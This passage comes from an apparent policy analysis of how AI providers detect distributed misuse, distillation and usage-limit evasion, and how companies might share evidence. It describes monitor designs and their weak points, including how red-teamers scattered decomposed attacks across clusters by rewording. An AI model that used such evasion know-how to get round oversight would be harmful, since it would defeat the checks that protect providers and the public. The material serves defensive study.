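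Timing can help find the rest. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar uses only the times when each request arrives and each answer ends. Suppose 40 accounts belong to unrelated customers, each waiting for an answer 20% of the time. On average eight accounts are busy, but the number typically varies between about five and eleven. If instead one operator runs eight copies of a program that take turns using the 40 accounts, and each copy sends its next request as soon as it has an answer, about eight accounts are still busy on average. But the number hardly changes, because whenever one account becomes idle, another starts. This steadiness reveals the operator, whatever the requests are about.

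Given 20% of the accounts in a pool, Khilar ranked the remaining accounts by how well their timing fitted. The tests used a live system with 742 API keys and real traffic from up to 3,069 accounts. For several common ways of dividing requests, a randomly chosen account from the pool ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time within 20 minutes. At 92%, about 240 of 3,000 outsiders would still rank above a typical member of the pool, so the ranking is useful for deciding which accounts to examine first but is not a good reason to close one. Khilar also tested a legitimate company that shared its work among ten keys, and it looked just like a campaign. Khilar points out that timing can show that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

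Usage limits make this kind of detection harder to escape. An operator can remove the pattern by keeping each copy of the program on its own account. Under loose limits, this doesn't reduce the work done. When limits were tight and the operator could run few requests at once, keeping each copy on its own account cut the work done to between 55% and 61% of what rotation allowed. A limit that evaders can get around by rotating accounts may therefore still be useful, because the rotation helps the provider find them.

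When a provider bans accounts quickly, the time before the ban limits each account's use more than the fixed usage limit does. Khilar quotes Anthropic as saying that it now often bans distillation accounts within two hours of their joining a campaign. Alibaba's accounts averaged 860 exchanges each on their peak day, a rate that would give an account about 72 exchanges in two hours. If each account cost a hypothetical $5, this would add about 7 cents to the cost of each exchange, compared with 0.4 cents at the 1,150 exchanges that Alibaba's accounts averaged overall.

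An operator who expected such quick bans would use each account as fast as possible. The Start tier's limits for Claude Fable 5.2 allow up to 600,000 tokens a minute, excluding cached input, or 72 million in two hours. That is enough for roughly 2,900 to 7,700 exchanges of the lengths estimated for February, and the cost of the account would again add less than a fifth of a cent to each. With detection this fast, the per-minute limits largely determine how much an operator can get from an account. Low limits for new accounts are then more useful than if accounts survived for weeks.

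Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that is the share of honest accounts wrongly banned, a service with ten million honest accounts could still ban up to 10,000 of them.

### Judging requests from many accounts together

When a dangerous task needs few requests, providers need to look more closely at what those requests add up to. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets worldwide. They divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic later identified the campaign by joining evidence from separate sessions. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

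Stateful monitoring tries to join the evidence while the requests are still arriving. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation so far and scores how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into numbers that represent its meaning and compares them with existing clusters of similar conversations from all accounts. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
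3. The cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
4. If the new request scores high by itself, or if enough moderately suspicious conversations have gathered in the cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether to allow the request.

Suppose an ordinary monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and the stateful monitor reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to more than 2.5. If five requests in one cluster, each from a different account, score 0.55 each, the ordinary monitor allows them all. But their total of 2.75 triggers a review, and the reviewing model may recognise them as parts of one break-in.

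Clusters also reduce the computation needed for the search. If a service has sorted 100,000 past conversations into 2,000 clusters, it compares a new conversation with 2,000 cluster averages instead of 100,000 conversations. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

### How well the stateful monitor worked

The test attacks divided exercises from hacking competitions among AI agents on separate accounts, so that no single conversation revealed the goal. Brown and colleagues hid 50 of these attacks in records of ordinary coding and web tasks, with either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. They compared the stateful monitor with the same language model judging one conversation at a time, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

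| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

To catch 85% of attacks in the larger stream, the ordinary monitor had to refuse about twice as many legitimate conversations as the stateful monitor did.

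The stateful monitor also caught attacks roughly 30% earlier. On a measure that focuses on the slowest cases, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under the ordinary monitor. Part of that gain comes from catching more attacks, since the measure counts a missed attack at its full length and the ordinary monitor caught only 68.3% of attacks in this comparison.

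Brown and colleagues say the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The recall figures in the table don't show this clearly, because the monitor leads by 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller stream and about 11 in the larger, at different false positive rates. They also say the monitor performs much better with 10 benign conversations per harmful one than with 100. A real service could have far more than 100, and more benign conversations would then fall into the same clusters as the attack.

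False positives are a more immediate problem. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, refusing 1.47% of the benign ones stops about 400 of them. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would wrongly stop about 147,000 a day. The benign conversations came from public collections, and a real service may have more security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack. The monitor also has to keep suspicious conversations for later comparison, so a model may compare one customer's conversation with a stranger's.

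Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They found that rewording could scatter one attack among neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues now compare each request with several related clusters and keep only the strongest evidence. The monitor was good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people reused variations of the same trick under different identities. It still misses attackers who work hard enough to disguise their tasks.

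A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, many of them completed by a language model. A monitor earned credit only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful task. In one transcript, that window fell between messages 25 and 68, so a first alarm at message 1 or message 71 earned no credit.

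For decomposed tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one 95% of the time. But every monitor was poor at raising an alert within the right period, which typically lasted only ten messages. The benchmark covers single conversations, and timing is unlikely to be easier when the ten messages come from ten accounts.

### Accounts that nobody can link

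*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a misuser who can divide a task among identities the provider cannot connect, and who can keep trying. It finds that no monitor relying only on the requests and the visible links between accounts can reliably stop the task without refusing too many honest requests. The paper concludes that defenders need reliable ways to link identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

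Making identities more expensive therefore hinders task decomposition, but much less than it hinders evasion of usage limits. Twelve new accounts cost about $3 at 26 cents each and $360 at $30 each. The higher price might deter a curious amateur, but not a well-funded criminal group. For the most dangerous capabilities, a provider would do better to restrict access to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

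Distillers have more trouble keeping their accounts unlinked. Collecting 260,000 exchanges at 100 per account takes 2,600 accounts, and the operator has to pay for them all, connect them to the internet and divide the work among them. Each task can leave the accounts with a shared trait that the provider can find.

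## Combining evidence from several providers

A misuser with accounts at several companies can make many requests in total while staying within each company's limit, just as the Newcastle researchers could spread their guesses over many shops.

Suppose a misuser wants to send 360 requests a day, and four companies each allow 100 a day per account. Companies A and B develop their own models. The third is a cloud platform that sells access to A's model, and the fourth is an aggregator that forwards its customers' requests to B.

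| Route | Requests a day | Who can tell which account sent them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's own service | 90 | A |
| B's own service | 90 | B |
| Cloud platform running A's model | 90 | The cloud platform |
| Aggregator forwarding to B | 90 | The aggregator |

None of the companies refuses any requests. A's model answers 180 requests, but A may see only 90 of them. B receives 180, but half arrive under the aggregator's name, mixed with requests from the aggregator's other customers.

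A joint limit of 100 requests a day would block 260 of the 360. It would also block some requests from an honest developer who sends 60 a day to each company to compare the answers. Many people have good reasons to use several AI services, so companies would do better to combine their evidence than to set a joint limit.

Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a misuser, and each of the four companies notices a sign in the same customer that is five times as common among misusers as among honest people. Any one company would put the chance of misuse at about 0.5%. If the four signs are independent, the companies together would put it at 38%. That justifies a closer look, though the customer is still more likely to be honest. If all four companies have noticed the same suspicious internet address, they have only one sign, and the chance is still about 0.5%.

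### What each company can see

CNAS divides the evidence into what a customer asks, who the customer appears to be, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. Developers and cloud platforms can each see all of this on their own services. But a request to Claude through AWS goes to AWS rather than Anthropic, and AWS promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer.

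Cloud platforms also have less reason than developers do to look for distillation. A developer loses its lead if a competitor copies its model, but a cloud platform sells many developers' models, including those of some companies accused of distillation.

An aggregator knows which customer sent each request but has no duty to tell anyone. Some distillers run the routing software themselves, in which case no outside company has that record.

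### How banks combine what they know

Every US bank reports to the same agency, FinCEN, but FinCEN knows only what the banks report. Someone who deposits $9,500 in cash at each of four banks on one day has deposited $38,000, and none of the banks has to file a currency transaction report. FinCEN learns of the deposits only if at least one bank becomes suspicious. If AI companies reported only customers who had crossed a threshold, a central agency for AI misuse would likewise miss anyone who stayed below it at each of several companies.

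Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets American financial institutions exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. It protects them from being sued for doing so if they register with FinCEN, check that the other institution has registered too, and keep the information confidential. Several thousand have registered, which shows that institutions find the protection attractive, but the number doesn't measure how much laundering the exchanges have uncovered. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank needs some reason to ask. In the four-bank example, a bank that considers $9,500 unremarkable has no reason to contact the other three.

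Singapore's central bank opened COSMIC, an information-sharing platform, in April 2024 with six large banks. It covers three risks in business banking: shell companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows several warning signs. If there are enough of them, the bank can ask another bank for information. If the signs are more serious, it can volunteer information or place an alert that the other banks can see. These conditions protect ordinary customers' privacy, but they can also keep a customer who looks only slightly odd to each bank off the platform.

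In 2020, five Dutch banks reversed this order by founding Transactie Monitoring Nederland, which first combined their business customers' payments, with codes in place of names, and then looked for suspicious patterns. It is the only one of these schemes designed to find a customer who looks normal at every bank. To do so, it had to process the payments of many innocent businesses.

A Dutch bill would have let banks jointly monitor payments above €100, including those of private individuals. In 2022 the country's data protection authority warned that this would make mass surveillance possible. A European Union regulation adopted in 2024, which applies from July 2027, restricts this kind of sharing mainly to higher-risk customers. The banks cut back their joint monitoring venture because of the law, so their decision is not evidence that joint monitoring fails to find launderers.

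### What AI companies share now

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks
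- threats, such as who is trying to gain unauthorised access and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It doesn't count the indicators they have shared or the accounts they have found as a result. A shared jailbreak helps a company's content checks more than its usage limits. To find a customer who spreads their usage over several companies, members need to share details of accounts, payments, connections or patterns of use.

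Some providers share information of that kind. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving technical indicators of distillation to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation.

The cooperation seems fairly limited, though. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that competition law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report if members warn each other about particular campaigns but do not plan a joint response.

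In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged American AI companies to correlate activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. This would take much more than the Forum's members can provide, because they include no aggregators or start-ups, and one leading developer, SpaceXAI, is not a member either.

| Scheme | What participants share | Legal basis | Who receives it |
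| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US bank reports | Large cash transactions and suspicious activity | Legal duty | FinCEN |
| Section 314(b) | Information about suspected laundering | Voluntary, with legal protection | Other registered institutions |
| COSMIC | Customers with several warning signs | Singaporean law that permits sharing | Participating banks and the central bank |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Voluntary agreement | The six members |
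| Anthropic's indicators | Technical signs of distillation | Voluntary | Other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities |

No organisation receives every AI company's reports of misuse. Many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2025 the government proposed a national centre for sharing information about AI security, which was still a proposal when CNAS wrote about it in June 2026. The White House announced a group in July 2026 that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, but they share information about software vulnerabilities rather than misuse, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

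### Does competition law stand in the way?

Competition law makes companies wary of exchanging information with rivals, because competitors could use the information to fix prices or divide up customers. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise this concern. Congress then exempted such sharing from the competition laws in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

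Distillation fits poorly under that law, because the distiller usually misuses a commercial service instead of breaking into a computer. The law also expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2014 statement did not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices. It thinks companies fear prosecution if they share large amounts of user data. But the legal risk depends heavily on what they share, because a company can warn others about a fraudulent payment card without disclosing its prices or how much its customers spend.

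The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would protect companies that share information in good faith about certain AI security risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by entities they control, when it seriously threatens national security. To rely on the exemption, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security, and it would need internal controls on other uses of the information it received. Ordinary fraud, such as the dating-app studio's, would probably fall outside the bill.

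A much more controversial part of the same bill would let companies agree to delay AI development or releases for security reasons, if they first notified the Department of Justice. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit brought in September by subscribers' lawyers, which accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption so they can agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Congress could separate the two parts of the bill so that the dispute over delays doesn't hold up warnings about fraudulent accounts.

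Just Security's article argues that guidance from the agencies would help but would not be enough, because it could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Its authors helped develop the proposal behind the bill, so they are not neutral, but the history of cybersecurity supports their argument. Companies still felt so uncertain after the 2014 statement that Congress passed a law the next year.

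### Privacy and trade secrets

Even if Congress passed the bill, it would settle only the question of competition law. The Stored Communications Act also restricts when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's rights or property, but CNAS says it is unsettled how this applies to industry-wide sharing. The Act is generally stricter about messages than about account records, and stricter about disclosure to the government than to other companies. Warning another company about a payment card therefore raises fewer difficulties than sending a customer's prompts to a government agency.

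CNAS proposes that companies share hashes instead of the underlying data. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and the same data always produces the same code. If two companies submit the same code for a phone number, they know they have a customer in common without exchanging the number. Technology companies already use a shared database of hashes to find copies of terrorist images and videos.

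Hashing protects some kinds of data better than others. For example, there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone with an ordinary computer can hash them all and find the one that matches a given hash. To prevent this, the forum would need to compute the hashes with a secret key that its members do not have.

Standard hashes are poorly suited to matching prompts because a hash changes completely when one word changes, and distillers send thousands of variations of the same prompt. Companies can instead use codes that stay similar when texts are similar, but these reveal more about what the customer wrote.

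Companies also have secrets to protect. A list of suspicious accounts may reveal a company's customers to a rival, and a detailed description of a warning sign may reveal how the company's detection works. Having an independent body match the codes would solve much of the first problem. To avoid the second, a company can report which accounts it found without explaining how, but other companies will then find it harder to judge whether to believe the report.

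### Mistakes that follow a customer everywhere

A customer who is wrongly banned by one provider can go to another, but sharing information between providers could remove that option. Suppose four providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of honest customers, and their mistakes are independent. Almost no honest customer who uses all four would lose every account. But if each provider automatically copied the others' bans, about 0.4% would lose every account, or 40,000 people out of ten million.

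The providers could instead wait until two of them had independently flagged a customer. If their mistakes were independent, this would wrongly exclude only about 60 of the ten million. But an unusual, honest customer is likely to look unusual to every provider, so the real number would be higher. Waiting would also catch fewer misusers. If each provider has a 30% chance of recognising a particular misuser, copying every ban catches 76% of misusers, and waiting for two flags catches 35%.

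A safer arrangement treats another company's warning as a reason to look at the account and requires each provider to find its own evidence before closing it. Singapore takes this approach with COSMIC, where a bank must make its own assessment rather than rely solely on another bank's alert. Warnings should also expire, and a company that discovers a mistake in a warning should have to tell everyone who received it.

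The Senate bill gives companies a legal reason to decide separately whether to exclude a customer. Its protection for information sharing does not cover boycotts, and if four competitors agreed to exclude a customer, that customer might well call the agreement a boycott.

### Should one body receive every report?

A central recipient could connect cases that no company can connect alone, and it could include cloud platforms and small developers that don't belong to the Forum. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a single centre to bring together information about AI threats. Meserole (2026), in his written testimony *The AI Security Landscape*, prefers to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. He heads one of those channels, but he also makes a good point that a channel that carries too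 much can bury important warnings.

American law enforcement has opened only about one in twenty currency transaction reports. If AI companies had to report every account that used its full daily allowance, most of the reports would presumably be about busy, honest customers.

A government agency would also process reports too slowly. Anthropic often bans distillation accounts within two hours, so the operator would have replaced an account many times before the agency had processed a report on it.

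CNAS recommends an industry forum for rapid exchanges alongside a national centre for broader threats, which seems the best way to divide the work. Companies could match account details with each other within minutes and send the national centre one report for each confirmed campaign. Anthropic's June case would then produce a single report instead of nearly 25,000. The centre would have a manageable number of cases to compare and would not need a record of everything that ordinary people ask AI models. But it would learn of a campaign only after the companies had found it by matching account details, so this arrangement depends on broad membership of the forum.

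The Forum also warns that companies will share less if the information they share voluntarily can trigger a legal duty to report. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring reports only of confirmed campaigns and leaving early suspicions to voluntary sharing.

### Models on the user's own computer

Providers that share information still cannot count requests that never reach any of them. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Such a user has no account with the developer and is limited only by the speed of the machine. A cloud company renting out the hardware can see how many processors the customer uses, but usually not what the model writes.

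The provider's other safeguards disappear too. Just Security's article notes that external monitors do not constrain a downloaded model and that users can cheaply train away its refusals.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that in mid-2026 these models were four to seven months behind the best ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. A spammer, or a studio that writes romantic messages under false names, can probably manage with a model six months behind. If providers combined their evidence well enough to make hosted models expensive for such people, many would buy or rent hardware instead.

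A distiller who wants the newest closed model does not have that choice. Only the developer and its partners run the model, so every answer has to come from a company that could share evidence. But once the distiller has trained a model on those answers and published the weights, anyone can use the copy without limit. Companies therefore have to combine their evidence while the distiller is still collecting answers.

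## Acting on suspected evasion without punishing ordinary users

Most of the accounts a provider flags as suspicious may belong to honest users. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are farmed. Its detector catches 95% of the farmed accounts, or 950, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. If the provider banned all 10,940 flagged accounts, it would ban more than ten honest customers for each farmed account.

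Few of the flagged accounts are farmed because farmed accounts are rare overall. If 10,000 of the million accounts were farmed, nearly half of the flagged accounts would be farmed too. A provider doesn't know how many accounts are farmed, but its staff can estimate the share among flagged accounts by closely reviewing 200 of them chosen at random. In the example, they would find about 17 farmed accounts.

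A second sign can help a great deal. Suppose 95% of farmed accounts and 1% of honest ones share a payment card with another account, and the provider acts only on accounts that both share a card and set off the detector.

| The provider acts on | Farmed accounts | Honest accounts | Share that are farmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The detector alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The detector and a shared card, if independent | about 900 | about 100 | 90% |
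| The detector and a shared card, if half of the honest accounts on the list share one | about 900 | about 5,000 | 15% |

The bottom row is a real danger because of firms like the one that pays for ten accounts with one card. The provider can tell which row applies by counting the honest accounts in its sample that share a card.

### When a pattern of deposits served as proof

Between 2012 and 2014, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized hundreds of bank balances because the deposits looked like structuring. It mostly used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property linked to an offence without first convicting the owner.

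For *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), auditors from the Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA) examined a random sample of 306 of the 431 civil cases from those years. They excluded five that did not belong in the sample and 23 in which they could not tell where the money had come from. In 252 of the remaining 278 (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had been involved in any crime besides the alleged structuring. The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants, petrol stations and scrap metal dealers.

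To get a warrant, agents gave a judge a list of transactions. In the 235 cases for which TIGTA obtained usable documents, 89% of the lists included amounts between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% included transactions on consecutive days. Only six cases included evidence from an interview with the owner before the seizure. In 68 cases, some transactions were above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would have been unlikely to make. Agents had a reason to seize the money before asking questions, since an owner who was warned could have moved it.

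The pattern was fairly good evidence of structuring. TIGTA read records of 229 interviews, and in 141 the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying under $10,000. Most of these people had probably broken the law as it stood. The IRS's mistake was to treat structuring as a sign of the kind of criminal enterprise its forfeiture programme existed to disrupt. The government took the money without establishing any other crime. The 91% may overstate how many owners were otherwise law-abiding, because agents who settled a case quickly had little reason to look for other crimes, and TIGTA thought that many of the patterns might point to tax avoidance.

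An AI provider can make the same mistake by correctly finding that one party controls thirty accounts but misjudging why. It therefore needs to know both how often it wrongly links accounts and how often correctly linked accounts belong to someone harmless.

In 54 of the interviews, owners gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable. Some, for example, had insurance policies that limited how much cash they could handle. In 43 of these cases, TIGTA found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. TIGTA attributes part of the problem to "quick hits", which the Department of Justice had encouraged. In these, task forces seized money and negotiated a settlement instead of spending longer on drug trafficking or money laundering cases. Agencies that helped could also ask for a share of the proceeds. Of the $57.5 million the government kept from civil structuring seizures in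 fiscal years 2012 to 2015, $25.3 million went to other agencies.

### How the IRS and Congress responded

In October 2014, before the audit began, the IRS changed its policy to stop seizing legally obtained money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. From June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time it responded to the audit.

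TIGTA wanted the government to return the $17.1 million without waiting for petitions, partly because some owners might be reluctant to deal with the IRS again. The IRS rejected that figure because the law did not require structured money to come from crime. That was correct, but the IRS's own manual gave the programme a narrower purpose.

Since the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another offence. The IRS must also notify owners and tell them about their right to a prompt court hearing. Structuring is still a crime wherever the money came from, but a pattern of deposits alone is no longer enough to justify a seizure.

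In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators confirmed that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report merely because a customer's transactions are at or near $10,000, and need not document a decision not to file (FinCEN, 2025). The guidance explains existing rules without changing them, and banks can still use automated monitoring. Since a suspicious activity report only flags activity for the government to review, evidence too weak to require one is also too weak to justify banning an AI customer who stops at 95 requests a day under a limit of 100.

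### What an evader has to know

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. He came back with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him it would have to report the payment. Ratzlaf then bought several cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different local bank. He knew that banks had to report larger sums, and a jury convicted him of structuring.

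In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reverse Ratzlaf's conviction for structuring. The law punished people who structured "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors therefore had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones, and intended to evade the report.

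On an AI service, it is easy to prove that a user knew about the limit, because a user who reaches it usually sees a message about it, but it is harder to prove that they intended to evade it. One person opens a second account to get another 100 requests, and another opens one because their employer wants work kept separate, but each has two accounts with the same phone number.

A test of intent would clear the employee but not a student who opens a second account to finish an essay. Nor would it have helped the 141 owners who admitted staying under $10,000, most of whom had committed no other known offence. They needed the rule Congress added in 2019, which depends on the purpose of the evasion. A provider could apply the same rule by counting the student's two accounts toward one limit and banning only people whose use is harmful.

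### Should evading a usage limit be an offence?

The best reason to make splitting usage across accounts an offense in itself is that it is often easier to prove than the harm behind it. A provider can show from its logs that one operator used thousands of accounts, but not what the operator did with the answers. The structuring law helps prosecutors in the same way, since they don't have to prove where the cash came from. Closing accounts is also a weak deterrent when a new one costs a few dollars.

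But an offence modelled on structuring would make the student a criminal. It would also let companies decide what is criminal. Public authorities set the $10,000 threshold and have kept it for decades, whereas a provider can halve a usage limit because it is short of computing power. A law against evading that limit would enforce the company's pricing. These objections seem to me decisive against making evasion alone an offence, but they don't apply to using stolen cards or false identities.

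At present, evasion is mainly a contractual matter. Toner (2026), who testified to the Senate in April, described the distillation campaigns against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as breaches of the companies' terms of service, "a contractual violation". A company can sue for breach of contract, but it first has to find out who was behind the accounts.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The test is whether someone got into a part of a system that was closed to them, not why they used a part that was open. The Act may still apply if a provider cuts off a distiller who then comes back through false accounts. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals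 court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records.

On this reading, someone who opens thirty accounts before any ban faces less legal risk than someone who does so after one. A usage limit falls between having no ban and having one, because the service refuses the user's 101st request but will accept another tomorrow, so it has not clearly withdrawn permission. Courts would probably treat ordinary splitting as a breach of terms, though someone who lied about their identity to open each account would have a weaker defence.

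Federal wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception. It fits the use of stolen cards well, and probably also free credit obtained under invented names. It is less certain whether the law covers someone who gives a false name but pays full price, although the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that wire fraud does not require intent to cause the victim financial loss.

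Sokhansanj thinks trade secret law is unlikely to help against distillation, because a model gives much the same answers to anyone with an account. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court did allow a trade secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes available online. But that case also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

### Bills and sanctions aimed at distillers and resellers

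The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would punish foreign distillers and the resellers who supply them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and the White House issued a memorandum about foreign distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates its cost at about $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

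As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have done at least one of the following:

- got round access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- used false or unauthorised credentials
- broken terms that specifically forbid using the answers to train other models

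The State Department would publish the names of attackers for up to five years. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add attackers and their suppliers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The president could also block their property in the United States.

The bill covers only foreign people and organisations, so it would not apply to an American student with two accounts. It covers a reseller only if the reseller knowingly supplies accounts that let customers get around a regional ban. A reseller that only helped customers in permitted countries exceed their usage limits would not be covered. The bill also protects services that hide people's locations so that those people can express themselves freely online.

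Officials could infer the purpose of requests from all the circumstances, including volume, pattern, timing and the use of coordinated accounts. This is sensible up to a point, since distillers don't disclose their purpose. But the IRS also inferred people's purpose from patterns in their bank deposits. Suppose a foreign software company uses ten accounts to compare an American model with its own in the month before a product launch. Its requests would be numerous, coordinated and timed as if to train a model, even though the company was only running tests.

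Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it. She argues that federal sanctions should not depend on terms of service, because these are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Instead, sanctions would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. She also expects the public list to rely on what AI companies tell the government, which could harm organisations that those companies wrongly identify. She would have the government publish a summary of its evidence for each name.

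Supporters of the bill stress how distillation helps China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Chinese companies use it to get around export controls on AI chips by copying American models instead of training their own from scratch. Hansen thinks the bill would give the United States time to develop its models safely. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the think tank IAPS proposes that the government go further and also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

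In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) doubts the case for punishment, objecting that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing but a malicious attack when Chinese labs train on American models' answers. This is a fair objection to calling distillation theft, but it doesn't excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names.

Sokhansanj questions how much distillation matters. He points out that DeepSeek was by far the smallest of the three distillers in Anthropic's February report, yet was among China's strongest AI developers. That argument has weakened since he wrote it in July. Anthropic later reported a far larger campaign by DeepSeek that month, and the American agencies say DeepSeek has also distilled other companies' models since 2024. He also thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop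 distillation.

The US government can already add companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials from several agencies approved adding those companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The new bill would require a vote on distillers, but it could not create the political will to act against them. Feldman et al. similarly argue that the government already has the tools to pursue resellers.

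A milder, bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Maldonado wants the same agency to write standards for detecting distillation, limiting abusive use and tracing who is responsible. Guidance won't deter distillers, but better detection would help providers flag fewer honest customers by mistake.

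### What each response costs someone wrongly flagged

Providers don't have to choose between banning an account and ignoring it.

| Response | What an honest customer loses | Does the customer notice? | What an evader can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
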